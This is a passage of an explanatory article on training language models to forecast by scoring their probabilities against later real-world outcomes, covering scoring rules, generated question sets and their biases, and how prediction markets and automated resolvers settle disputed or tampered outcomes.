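# Elapsed time as a verification signal: training AI on predictions graded by real-world outcomes

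## How a later event can grade an earlier prediction

A language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, can learn to forecast without anyone marking its answers. A developer asks the model how likely an event is, finds out later whether it happened, and scores the model's probability against the result. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that earned good scores. Weather forecasters were scoring probabilities this way by 1950. Since 2024, university groups and companies have used the method to train language models on questions about politics, business, science and sport.

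*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question that opened on a forecasting website on 17 April 2023: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" SpaceX, which builds the Starship rocket, had received its launch licence three days earlier and had just called off an attempt because of a frozen valve. For the answer to be Yes, the rocket had to leave the pad intact and under its own power by the end of 30 April. Starship lifted off on 20 April, so the outcome counts as 1. A model that had read all this on 17 April and answered 70% would score 0.09, the square of the difference between 0.7 and 1. If the rocket had not lifted off by the deadline, the outcome would have been 0 and the score 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a model that answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

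### Why anyone wants grades of this kind

Developers usually refine a language model with examples and ratings from people. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits on this approach. Expert labels are expensive and hard to produce in bulk, and once a model approaches or surpasses its supervisors in some field, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it further. Forecasting adds another difficulty, because on 17 April nobody, including experts, could have marked "70%" right or wrong.

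When a program can check a model's answers, developers don't need a human to rate them. *Reinforcement learning* means letting a model attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a number (the reward), and adjusting the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the case where a program computes the reward by checking the answer. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, and any other answer earns nothing. Such programs exist for only some kinds of task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics (software compares the answer or verifies the proof), code (the program runs against tests), formal logic, factual questions that a database can settle, and games. When someone asks whether a rocket will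 fly this month, no program can yet check the answer.

A forecasting question may have no true answer when the model predicts, but it will acquire one, which is why *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places forecasting in a "gray zone of verifiability". *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) had already described the advantage of such questions. People want good answers to questions that are too hard for them, but for many of these, such as open problems in philosophy, they may be unable to recognise a better answer. Forecasting questions are also hard, but almost anyone can grade the predictions after the event.

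An easier substitute is to have a second language model judge the forecast immediately. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a judge re-evaluates the same information the forecaster had, so the judge's biases enter the reward. (The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the outcome-based alternative, but the objection holds regardless.) A judge on 17 April knows only about the licence and the frozen valve, and can at most decide that 70% is a reasonable estimate given those facts. A news report from 20 April shows whether the rocket took off, which neither model knew. In practice, another language model often reads the report and can make mistakes, but reading that a rocket took off is much easier than estimating in advance whether it will.

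### The parts

The *predictor* is the model in training. It sees only information dated up to the *cutoff*, here 17 April. The *resolver* is the person, program or separate model that later determines what happened, using evidence published after the cutoff. This step is called *resolution*. The *horizon* is the time between prediction and resolution, which is three days in the Starship case.

Questions built from news work the same way. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The predictor gets articles published up to the cutoff of 15 January, and the resolver uses articles published after it. The resolver never sees the prediction, so it cannot lean towards the predictor's answer when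 the evidence is unclear.

A model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date on which its training data ends, matters just as much. If the cutoff is in the summer of 2023, the training data may well include reports of the Starship launch. If so, the model would be recalling the April outcome rather than predicting it. Halawi and colleagues therefore tested their system only on questions published after 1 June 2023, which was later than the knowledge cutoffs of the models they used.

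### Scoring a probability

The Starship case uses the *Brier score*, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The main alternative is the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. In their comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues credit the log score to I. J. Good (1952).

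The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1. Lowering the forecast to 0.1% adds less than 0.02 to the Brier score, but it drops the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, and the log score has no floor. Turtel and colleagues therefore keep forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% when they train with the log score. Both scores are *proper scoring rules*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

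A correct probability earns the best Brier score on average, but it can lose to a reckless forecast on any single question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* uses the example of a die. The right probability of rolling a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, a forecaster who said 1/6 gets a score of 0.69, while one who was certain of a six gets a perfect 0. Over many rolls, the first forecaster averages 0.14 and the second 0.83. In mathematics, a correct answer earns full marks every time, but a training run on forecasts needs many resolved questions before good forecasting scores better than lucky guessing.

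*Calibration* is a property of many predictions taken together. Events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that about 30% of them should therefore fail to happen. A forecaster whose "70%" events all happen is badly calibrated, because it should have given them a probability close to 100%.

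The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups forecasts of similar probability and averages the gap between each group's mean forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by group size. Suppose a model assigns 70% to fifty events, of which 30 happen (60%), and 20% to another fifty, of which 10 happen (20%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

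A forecaster can have a low ECE without being useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has an ECE of zero but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. The Brier score also reflects this ability. That forecaster averages 0.21, and anyone who can tell wet days from dry ones and gives sensible probabilities gets a lower score, which is better.

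### From rain to language models

The rain example is essentially Glenn Brier's. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where scoring systems had a poor reputation because a forecaster could often score better by "playing the system" than by reporting an honest opinion. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he proposed the squared-error score to solve this problem. He applied it to ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.) He also grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it had rained, which is now called a calibration check. The stated probabilities bore some relation to the weather, but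 the forecaster's scale needed adjusting.

Brier graded people's forecasts. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988), an early work of reinforcement learning, clearly shows the step from grading forecasts to training a machine. Sutton noted that a system learning to predict can take its examples from the ordinary sequence of its observations, with no "special supervisor or teacher". If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the conventional method stores both forecasts and compares them with Saturday's weather. Sutton's *temporal-difference* method treats Tuesday's better-informed forecast as a stand-in for the outcome and immediately raises the prediction for days like Monday. Only the last forecast before Saturday is compared with the actual weather. Sutton argued that this method takes less memory and learns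 faster than the conventional one.

Researchers have mostly graded language models' forecasts in the conventional way, by waiting for the outcome. They first needed a set of dated questions, which Zou and colleagues supplied in Autocast. It contains 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date. The best model tested in 2022 answered 65% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human participants and 50% for guessing.

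Two years later, Halawi and colleagues had a language model write out reasoning and forecasts for past questions, used the outcomes to select the attempts that had beaten the human crowd, and trained a model to imitate them. The complete system, which also searched for news and averaged several forecasts, reached a Brier score of 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Lightning Rod Labs with two academic co-authors, used outcomes to calculate the reward directly. The model's reward was the negative of its Brier score on each of 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events.

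By October 2026 the method again resembled Sutton's weather forecaster, with repeated predictions of the same event. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Georgia Tech and Amazon, has a model search for news and forecast an event on several dates, then grades each forecast against the final result. This produces 3,965 graded tasks from 1,028 events. Unlike in Sutton's method, the model does not learn from the change between one date and the next, but it now learns from each event about early evidence as well as late.

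The recent success of AI forecasters is evidence that language models can forecast well, but it is not much evidence about what training on outcomes adds. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, much of the recent improvement comes from the growth of general-purpose language models, and the best systems add techniques such as combining models from different firms or buying access to unusual data.

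### Replaying the past or waiting for the future

A developer can get outcomes in two ways. One is a *backtest*, in which the developer picks an event that is already over, hides everything published after some earlier date, and has the model predict the outcome. Zou and colleagues call this "retrodiction" and point out that people cannot train this way. Nobody who knows that the Soviet Union collapsed can sincerely estimate how likely that was from the viewpoint of 1980. A model that has never read about an event does not have this problem, and because the answers already exist, a developer can grade thousands of forecasts without waiting. Most of the training described above works this way. Its weakness is that the answer can leak, which Xu and colleagues say can happen through the documents the model reads or through what it absorbed during its original training.

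The other way is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, describes a system that collects questions at 20:00 each day and looks for the answers at 20:30 the next evening. The answer can't leak to the model because it doesn't exist when the model predicts, but training has to wait for the events to happen.

Either way, the grade is worth learning from only if five things hold:

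- Someone can observe the outcome. A rocket launch leaves a public record; what a minister privately intended usually does not.
- The question has one answer. The words "intact and under its own power" are there so that two readers of the same news report will agree.
- The answer arrives while it can still be of use to the training run.
- The predictor has no access to the answer, whether in the documents it reads or in its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
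- The forecast does not change the event. A rocket is indifferent to what anyone predicts about it, but a widely read forecast that a bank will fail can help to bring the failure about.

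## Making training questions from dated records

A backtest needs questions that someone could sensibly have asked in the past and whose answers are now on record. People write such questions for forecasting websites, but slowly. A language model can write them in bulk from any collection of dated documents, provided the developer controls what the model reads.

### From an archive to an answered question

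In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues build each question in five steps:

1. Choose a cutoff and freeze the collection there. They used English-language news from public outlets and left out any article with a missing or ambiguous publication time.
2. Have a language model write a yes-or-no question about an event whose outcome should become known later, using only what had appeared by the cutoff.
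3. Give the predictor the question and articles from before the cutoff, and withhold everything later.
4. Have the resolver look for the outcome in later sources. Their resolver was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model.
5. Discard the question if the resolver cannot settle it with high confidence.

Step 2 withholds later articles from both the question writer and the predictor, because a writer with access to the outcome can reveal it through the question's wording or even its subject.

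The wording also has to make step 4 possible. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies the same steps to the reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. These reports list risks at length but rarely give their likelihood. One generated question is whether the betting company DraftKings will disclose in a filing, by 30 June 2025, that a state-level ban has made it cease all sports betting or online gambling in any state where it was active on 8 November 2024. The question specifies the event, the starting point, the deadline and where the evidence must appear. No later document could settle a vaguer question about the same risk, such as "Will regulation hurt DraftKings?"

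### The Future-as-Label experiment

The news pipeline produced 5,620 questions about politics, economics, corporate actions and other subjects, with horizons from days to several weeks. Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 of them, with cutoffs from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025, and held back the other 500 for testing, with cutoffs from 1 February 2025 onwards. They also tested on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting website Metaculus. The predictor was Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion weights, and the reward was the log score.

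They compared the trained model with three untrained alternatives: a single forecast from the original model, the median of seven forecasts from the original model, and Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large.

| Test set and model | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.2472 | −0.7210 | 0.2175 |
| Metaculus: median of seven forecasts | 0.2390 | −0.7000 | 0.2289 |
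| Metaculus: Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.2111 | −0.6828 | 0.1905 |
| Metaculus: Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.1793 | −0.5738 | 0.1042 |
| Generated: Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.2432 | −0.7166 | 0.1732 |
| Generated: median of seven forecasts | 0.2481 | −0.7045 | 0.1864 |
| Generated: Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.2260 | −0.7138 | 0.1695 |
| Generated: Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.1979 | −0.5978 | 0.0598 |

Training cut the Brier score by 27% on Metaculus and by 19% on the generated questions. Calibration error fell by about half on Metaculus and by about two thirds on the generated questions. Asking the untrained model seven times had little effect. It improved the Brier score on Metaculus but worsened it on the generated questions, and calibration got slightly worse on both. So training did more than remove random variation between answers.

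The untrained models were weak baselines, however. Answering 50% to every question earns a log score of −0.693, which beats the untrained Qwen3-32B on both test sets and Qwen3-235B on one. A model that starts out this weak can improve a good deal just by learning how often such questions resolve Yes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at roughly 30% on Metaculus. If the 293 test questions were typical, a constant forecast of 30% would have earned a Brier score of about 0.21, which alone would account for about half of the improvement. The trained model did better than that, so it probably also learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But Turtel and colleagues did not include a constant forecast in their comparisons, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from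 each.

They also did not train a model on the same questions and outcomes by ordinary supervised learning, which would show whether reinforcement learning matters. They did not train one on shuffled outcomes either, which would show how much a model gains from practice at stating cautious probabilities, regardless of the events. And because they did not train Qwen3-235B, their finding that a trained small model beats an untrained large one is weak evidence about the effect of size.

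Lightning Rod, the company behind the study, cited these results in *Using the future to train prediction models* when it launched a paid question generator, Data Generation From News. *The Future is the Label*, on the company's website, calls the method "our core proprietary methodology". But the company has released the training questions and the trained model, so outsiders can check the scores and run the missing comparisons.

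### Hospital charts and trade statistics

The five steps work on any record that tracks something over time. A hospital chart suits them well because the answer is usually in the same chart, a few notes later.

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised critical-care records that qualified researchers can access. They took 702 admissions with at least nine dated notes each, put the notes in order and cut each chart at a random moment before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the notes from before the cut and wrote about ten questions per chart on the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or a transfusion, whether the sputum culture would grow a harmful organism, or whether the patient would die. In a separate step, the same model answered the questions from the notes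 after the cut, and the researchers dropped any it could not answer.

Their paper illustrates this with an invented patient who has severe pneumonia. Forty-eight hours after admission, the notes describe worsening oxygen needs and laboured breathing, but the patient is not on a ventilator. The question is whether the patient will need one during this admission. According to notes from the following night, doctors put the patient on a ventilator, so the answer is Yes.

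The charts yielded 6,900 questions, a quarter of which had the answer Yes. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 6,400 of these and tested it on 500 about other patients. They trained a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed. The Brier score fell from 0.199 to 0.145 and the ECE from 0.127 to 0.040.

Before training, the model's Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast of 24.8%. Its probabilities were poor, but it could partly rank the risks. Given one question that turned out Yes and one that turned out No, it assigned the higher probability to the Yes about 70% of the time. Lightning Rod therefore goes too far when it concludes, in its own account of the study, that the untrained model "adds no predictive value". Training improved the probabilities and raised that 70% to 80%.

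The trained model also scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5, at 0.1453 against 0.1457. The two are effectively tied, especially since the 500 questions, at about ten per chart, come from only about fifty admissions. Turtel and colleagues add that their data come from a single centre, that the automated labels contain errors, and that either model's original training data may have included MIMIC-III. They also chose the final version of their model by its "validation performance", but they describe only a training set and a test set.

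In both the news study and the clinical study, a language model reads later documents and judges what happened. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) instead calculates outcomes from a monthly index of supply disruption, which economists compute from trade data for 25 countries and 88 products. A "shock" is a month-to-month rise in the index of at least one standard deviation of its past monthly changes. In October 2025 the index for furniture was 0.53 and the standard deviation was 0.35, so the answer for November would be Yes if the index exceeded 0.88.

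The predictor, again gpt-oss-120b, received recent news along with the current and previous values of the index. The researchers trained it on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025 and tested it on 452 from October 2025 to January 2026. Shocks followed in about 10% of the test cases overall, but in 35% of the tenth that the trained model rated riskiest. For the tenth that GPT-5 rated riskiest, the rate was 9%, no better than chance.

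The Brier scores from the three studies that include a constant forecast look like this:

| Records | Untrained model | Trained model | GPT-5 | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 0.199 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.200 |
| Company filings | 0.238 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.224 |
| Supply-chain index | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.095 |

The constant forecast is always the share of Yes answers in the training data. Untrained versions of the model beat it only slightly, if at all, and GPT-5 did clearly worse than it on the supply-chain questions. The trained models beat it by 12% to 27%. This is better evidence than *Future-as-Label* offers that the models learned more from the outcomes than how often to expect a Yes.

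It is less clear what the model learned from these questions. Turtel and colleagues credit the supply-chain model with finding early warnings in the news, but they did not test a version without news or a simple statistical forecast based on the index. In the one example they print of the trained model's reasoning, the model first estimates the chance of a shock from past index changes, getting 35% under one assumption and 16% under another. It then considers the news, finds it mixed, and settles on 30%. A short formula based on past index changes might have done nearly as well. The test also covers only four months, and one worldwide change in trade could decide many of the 452 answers.

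### How the choice of questions distorts the signal

One advantage of the supply-chain questions is that nobody decides which cases are interesting enough to ask about. Every country and product gets the same question every month, and 113 of them over four months make exactly 452 questions. With news, an editor decides what to report, and a language model then decides what to ask.

The distortion is worst when the language model writes the question from the article that reports the outcome. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used this method because it supplies the answer along with the question. One of their sample questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, comes from that day's live coverage in *The Guardian*. But the question implies that parliament will confirm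 somebody by that date, which a forecaster could not have assumed some weeks earlier.

Such sets need heavy filtering. For their training data, Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles and had a model write three questions from each. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. It then picked the best question from each article, but over 40% of those still contained the answer. After rewriting and further filters, 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions remained, or 7%. Training a model on the unfiltered questions made it worse. The researchers acknowledge that a set drawn only from news still has a skewed mix of subjects, and that newspapers report some events late, which makes those events easier to predict.

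Filters of this kind catch bad questions one at a time, but they don't correct bias in which events the questions cover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why questions written afterwards differ from those people ask in advance. For example, newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but rarely that schools in Washington are staying open, so questions taken straight from articles tend to have the answer Yes.

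Articles also contain details that no forecaster would have thought to ask about. One generated question is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster who didn't know the question's source would put the chance close to zero, but anyone who knows it came from a news article will say Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in this set are too specific in the same way, though they call that judgement subjective.

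Generated questions can also leave out companies that have closed. If a firm closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model working from later news is unlikely to generate a question about the firm's third-quarter revenue that year. That question would have been reasonable in 2024, and the correct answer was zero. A predictor trained only on surviving firms will underestimate how often firms fail. The study of company filings could have a similar problem, because its answers come only from the same firm's later filings. A firm that collapses may stop filing, and a setback that a firm doesn't disclose can be counted as a No.

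The Detroit question comes from Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated from articles published between 2020 and 2024. To avoid the surplus of Yes answers, they told the model to write one Yes question and one No question per article. It also wrote two multiple-choice questions per article, inventing three wrong options for each. Another model scored every question on seven criteria, including whether it leaked the answer, and they kept those that scored at least 13 out of 14.

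Having equal numbers of Yes and No answers doesn't remove the clues, though. One question with the answer No asks whether the key prosecution witness in a New York trial will be "someone other than Michael Cohen". That wording strongly suggests that the witness was Cohen.

Paleka and colleagues measured how well a model could answer using such clues alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on later ones. It was given only the questions and any answer options, and it was too old to have learned about the test events. The main text of their paper reports accuracy above 80% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. The appendix instead gives a figure of up to 80% for the four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%. When they rebuilt the four-option set with newer models and better instructions, accuracy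 fell to 55%, still more than twice the rate for guessing.

Some of that success could reflect general knowledge, since even a weak model can learn that incumbents often win. But the same test gave only 55% on questions written by people for Metaculus and 59% on those for Manifold, another forecasting website. General knowledge should have helped there too, so most of the extra accuracy on the generated questions probably comes from how the model wrote them.

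This matters for training because a model earns the same reward whether it reasons well about the world or picks up the question writer's habits. The model also learns how often the answer is Yes. Suppose 70% of the training questions end in Yes, and the model learns to say 70% when it has little information. If people then ask it such questions and only 30% end in Yes, its average Brier score would be 0.37, far worse than the 0.25 it could get by always answering 50%.

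*Future-as-Label* is less exposed to this problem because its question writer works from articles published before the outcome, so it can write questions about the doomed firm's revenue. However, the subjects still follow the news, and the last step, resolution, selects on the outcome. News outlets usually report an event that happens but often publish nothing when it doesn't, so a resolver that requires clear evidence may discard more questions whose answer is No than Yes. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the automated steps "may introduce biases or coverage gaps", but they did not measure any. Customers of the commercial version also add their own preferences. Lightning Rod's *Build a labeled forecasting dataset from real world news in 10 minutes* has the user choose articles with a search term such as "election" and supply sample questions, which the model often follows more closely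 than its written instructions.

### Partial remedies

One fix is to alter the questions after they are written. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had a language model change the key names in a question while keeping its theme, then looked up the answer to the new version. A question about school closures in Nevada might become one about closures in Washington. They call this "reference class spanning" and used it to help build a set of 2,621 questions. The method produces plausible questions whose answer is No, but Paleka and others call it a partial fix in a 2025 review, because the altered questions keep the excessive detail of the originals.

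A more thorough remedy is to write the questions before anyone can know the answers. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch did this between 27 September and 2 October 2025. Their system used 2,500 news articles and company forecasts to draft 14,073 questions about the rest of the year, and kept 1,499 after strict checks for quality and clarity. The team then waited until January 2026 to resolve them. Although nobody had set a quota, 29.1% resolved Yes, close to the Metaculus figure. The subjects still reflected the news, with 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and outside forecasters judged about one in six of a sample to be trivial or uninteresting.

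Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, also take questions from public calendars and schedules to rely less on headlines. A football match or a central bank meeting yields a question whether or not the result is newsworthy. Their system generates each question before the outcome exists, removes duplicates, allows at most two questions per event, and favours subjects and sources that have come up less often. They note that the final mix still depends on how many suitable questions each source can supply. Calendars are also biased towards scheduled events, so they include elections and earnings reports but not coups or bank failures.

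## Deciding what happened: ambiguous outcomes and wrong labels

Once a question's deadline passes, someone has to compare its wording with the evidence and record a 1 or a 0. This is usually easy, but the wording can be ambiguous even when the evidence is clear. In June 2025, while traders on Polymarket were betting on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July, he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading on this question at over $200 million. Everyone could see what he wore, but traders disagreed about whether an outfit with no tie and no matching set is a suit. The market first resolved to Yes and then, after a dispute, to No, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. A forecaster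 who predicted his clothes exactly could therefore have been graded right or wrong.

Prediction markets are a good place to study such failures because traders who lose money on a bad ruling complain in public, while nobody complains about a mislabelled training question. A model trained on Polymarket questions, like Lightning Rod's in 2025, is graded by the market's rulings, including any wrong ones.

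### Who settles the question

A developer can leave the decision to a program that reads one fixed data source, to a language model that searches the web, or to people.

The fixed source takes the least work, because once the program exists, each further answer takes almost none, as with the monthly trade index behind the supply-chain questions. But the program copies whatever the source shows, including its errors. One Polymarket question was whether DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March 2025, and under its rules the answer depended on the total shown on a tracking website. The site showed more than $3 billion, but Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that the total rested on false figures from DOGE itself.

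A language model can handle questions that no database covers, at low cost. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, cites about half a US cent per question for one such system. Kota also tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market whose own staff settle the bets. Each model received the same search results, up to ten per question, and had to answer Yes or No. The best model agreed with Kalshi 82% of the time, compared with 59% for answering No to every question.

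The models often treated missing evidence as proof that nothing had happened. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* during its 51st season. He did, but the ten search results didn't mention him, and all three models answered No. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 in a period that ended on 1 January 2026. The index had passed that level, but the search found only old forecasts, and all three models again answered No.

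Adding more models helped little. If the three had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right only 83% of the time because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama-3.3-70B was wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek-V3 was wrong. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, since a model could abandon a right answer after another argued confidently for a wrong one. All three models are well behind the current ones, and a single search per question provides little evidence for deciding what happened.

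Human resolvers are slower and more expensive. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to resolve questions carefully with AI assistance, and each question took 13 minutes. At that rate, the 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label* would take about 1,100 hours.

Polymarket uses human review only for contested outcomes. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket's documentation. The proposal stands unless another person challenges it with a bond of the same size. After a second challenge, the question goes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who debate for a day or two and then vote over about two more days. According to Kota, about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, and Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote.

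This arrangement is weak because voters may have bet on the answer. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal investigation from 2026, found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome in nearly one in five disputes over the past year. In most disputes, the ten largest holders had over half the votes. The foundation behind UMA says that it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints come from traders who lost. One voter who bets on the cases he judges argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on them.

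Wen and colleagues had language models with web search settle 259 of these disputed markets, and the best model matched the final ruling in 89.6% of them. An inexpensive model can therefore usually reach the same ruling as the token vote, but their agreement doesn't show that either is right. For example, a model that called Zelensky's outfit a suit would have been counted as mistaken.

### Where questions break down

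Vague wording causes the disputes with the most money at stake. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, describes a market that required a "permanent" peace, which left traders to argue over whether an interim agreement qualified. Even an apparently clear word like "suit" becomes ambiguous when a president wears something that only partly fits the description. Wen and colleagues found little evidence that careless question writers are to blame. They gave four models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and the best model could tell them apart only 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing, though a human lawyer might do better.

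Sources can also disagree. On 29 October 2025, just before a bet on it was due to resolve, a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, showed that Russian forces had taken a railway in the Ukrainian city of Kupiansk. Two rival maps showed no such advance, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The rules can name one map in advance, which settles how the bet resolves, but that map may still be wrong.

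Published figures may change later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers. The answer to a question about Enron's reported profit for 2000 may therefore depend on whether the resolver checks documents from the time or a current database. Question writers can avoid this by specifying which release of a figure counts.

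Sometimes the figure needed to decide a question is never published. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 halted data collection for one of Bosse and colleagues' questions, so neither Yes nor No was a justified answer. Forecasting websites *annul* such questions, canceling them without scoring anyone.

Other events happen only in part. The 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship ended with two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes. In March 2025, a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to Yes although the two countries had no official agreement, according to Craig, a reporter for DL News.

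Even a clear event can be hard to label if the news comes late. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. Polymarket had a market on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. Protos reports that the market's rules referred to the date of the sale, yet Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, because official resolution comes later and depends on the dispute process. A training system that checks for answers soon after a deadline can make the same mistake as Polymarket, recording a No for an event that has happened but that nobody has reported yet.

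### Tampering with the source

When a published map or measurement settles bets, people have a reason to alter it. On 15 November 2025, traders could bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the end of that day. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15* reproduces the market's rules, which required only that the ISW map show any part of one intersection in red. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a Russian advance there, the bet resolved, and the advance then vanished from the map.

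The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which it had removed before normal work began on 16 November. ISW places the edit in the night of 15 to 16 November, American Eastern time, but 404 Media reports that the map already showed the town as captured on the morning of the 15th. According to Responsible Statecraft, traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to gain as much as 33,000%. ISW took a map researcher's name off its website on 18 November, and a source said that it had fired him. ISW has not confirmed the firing, and its statement does not mention betting, so the motive remains unproven.

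Any program that correctly applied the rule while the false advance was on the map would have recorded a Yes. Under the rules, a later loss of control would not count, so correcting the map would not necessarily have corrected the answer. ISW now adds a note when the day's changes are final, and a resolver that waits for the note would at least avoid reading a map that is still being edited.

A second case of suspected tampering involves a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris on 15 April 2026 would exceed about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The sensor had recorded a sudden rise that no other station in the area showed. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*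 (2026) reports that technicians from the French weather service inspected the station and that the service then filed a complaint with the airport police. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport. Comparing the reading with nearby stations would have exposed the problem in this case, because heating a sensor doesn't change the weather, but such a comparison doesn't help when people change the event itself.

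### How often an automated resolver is wrong

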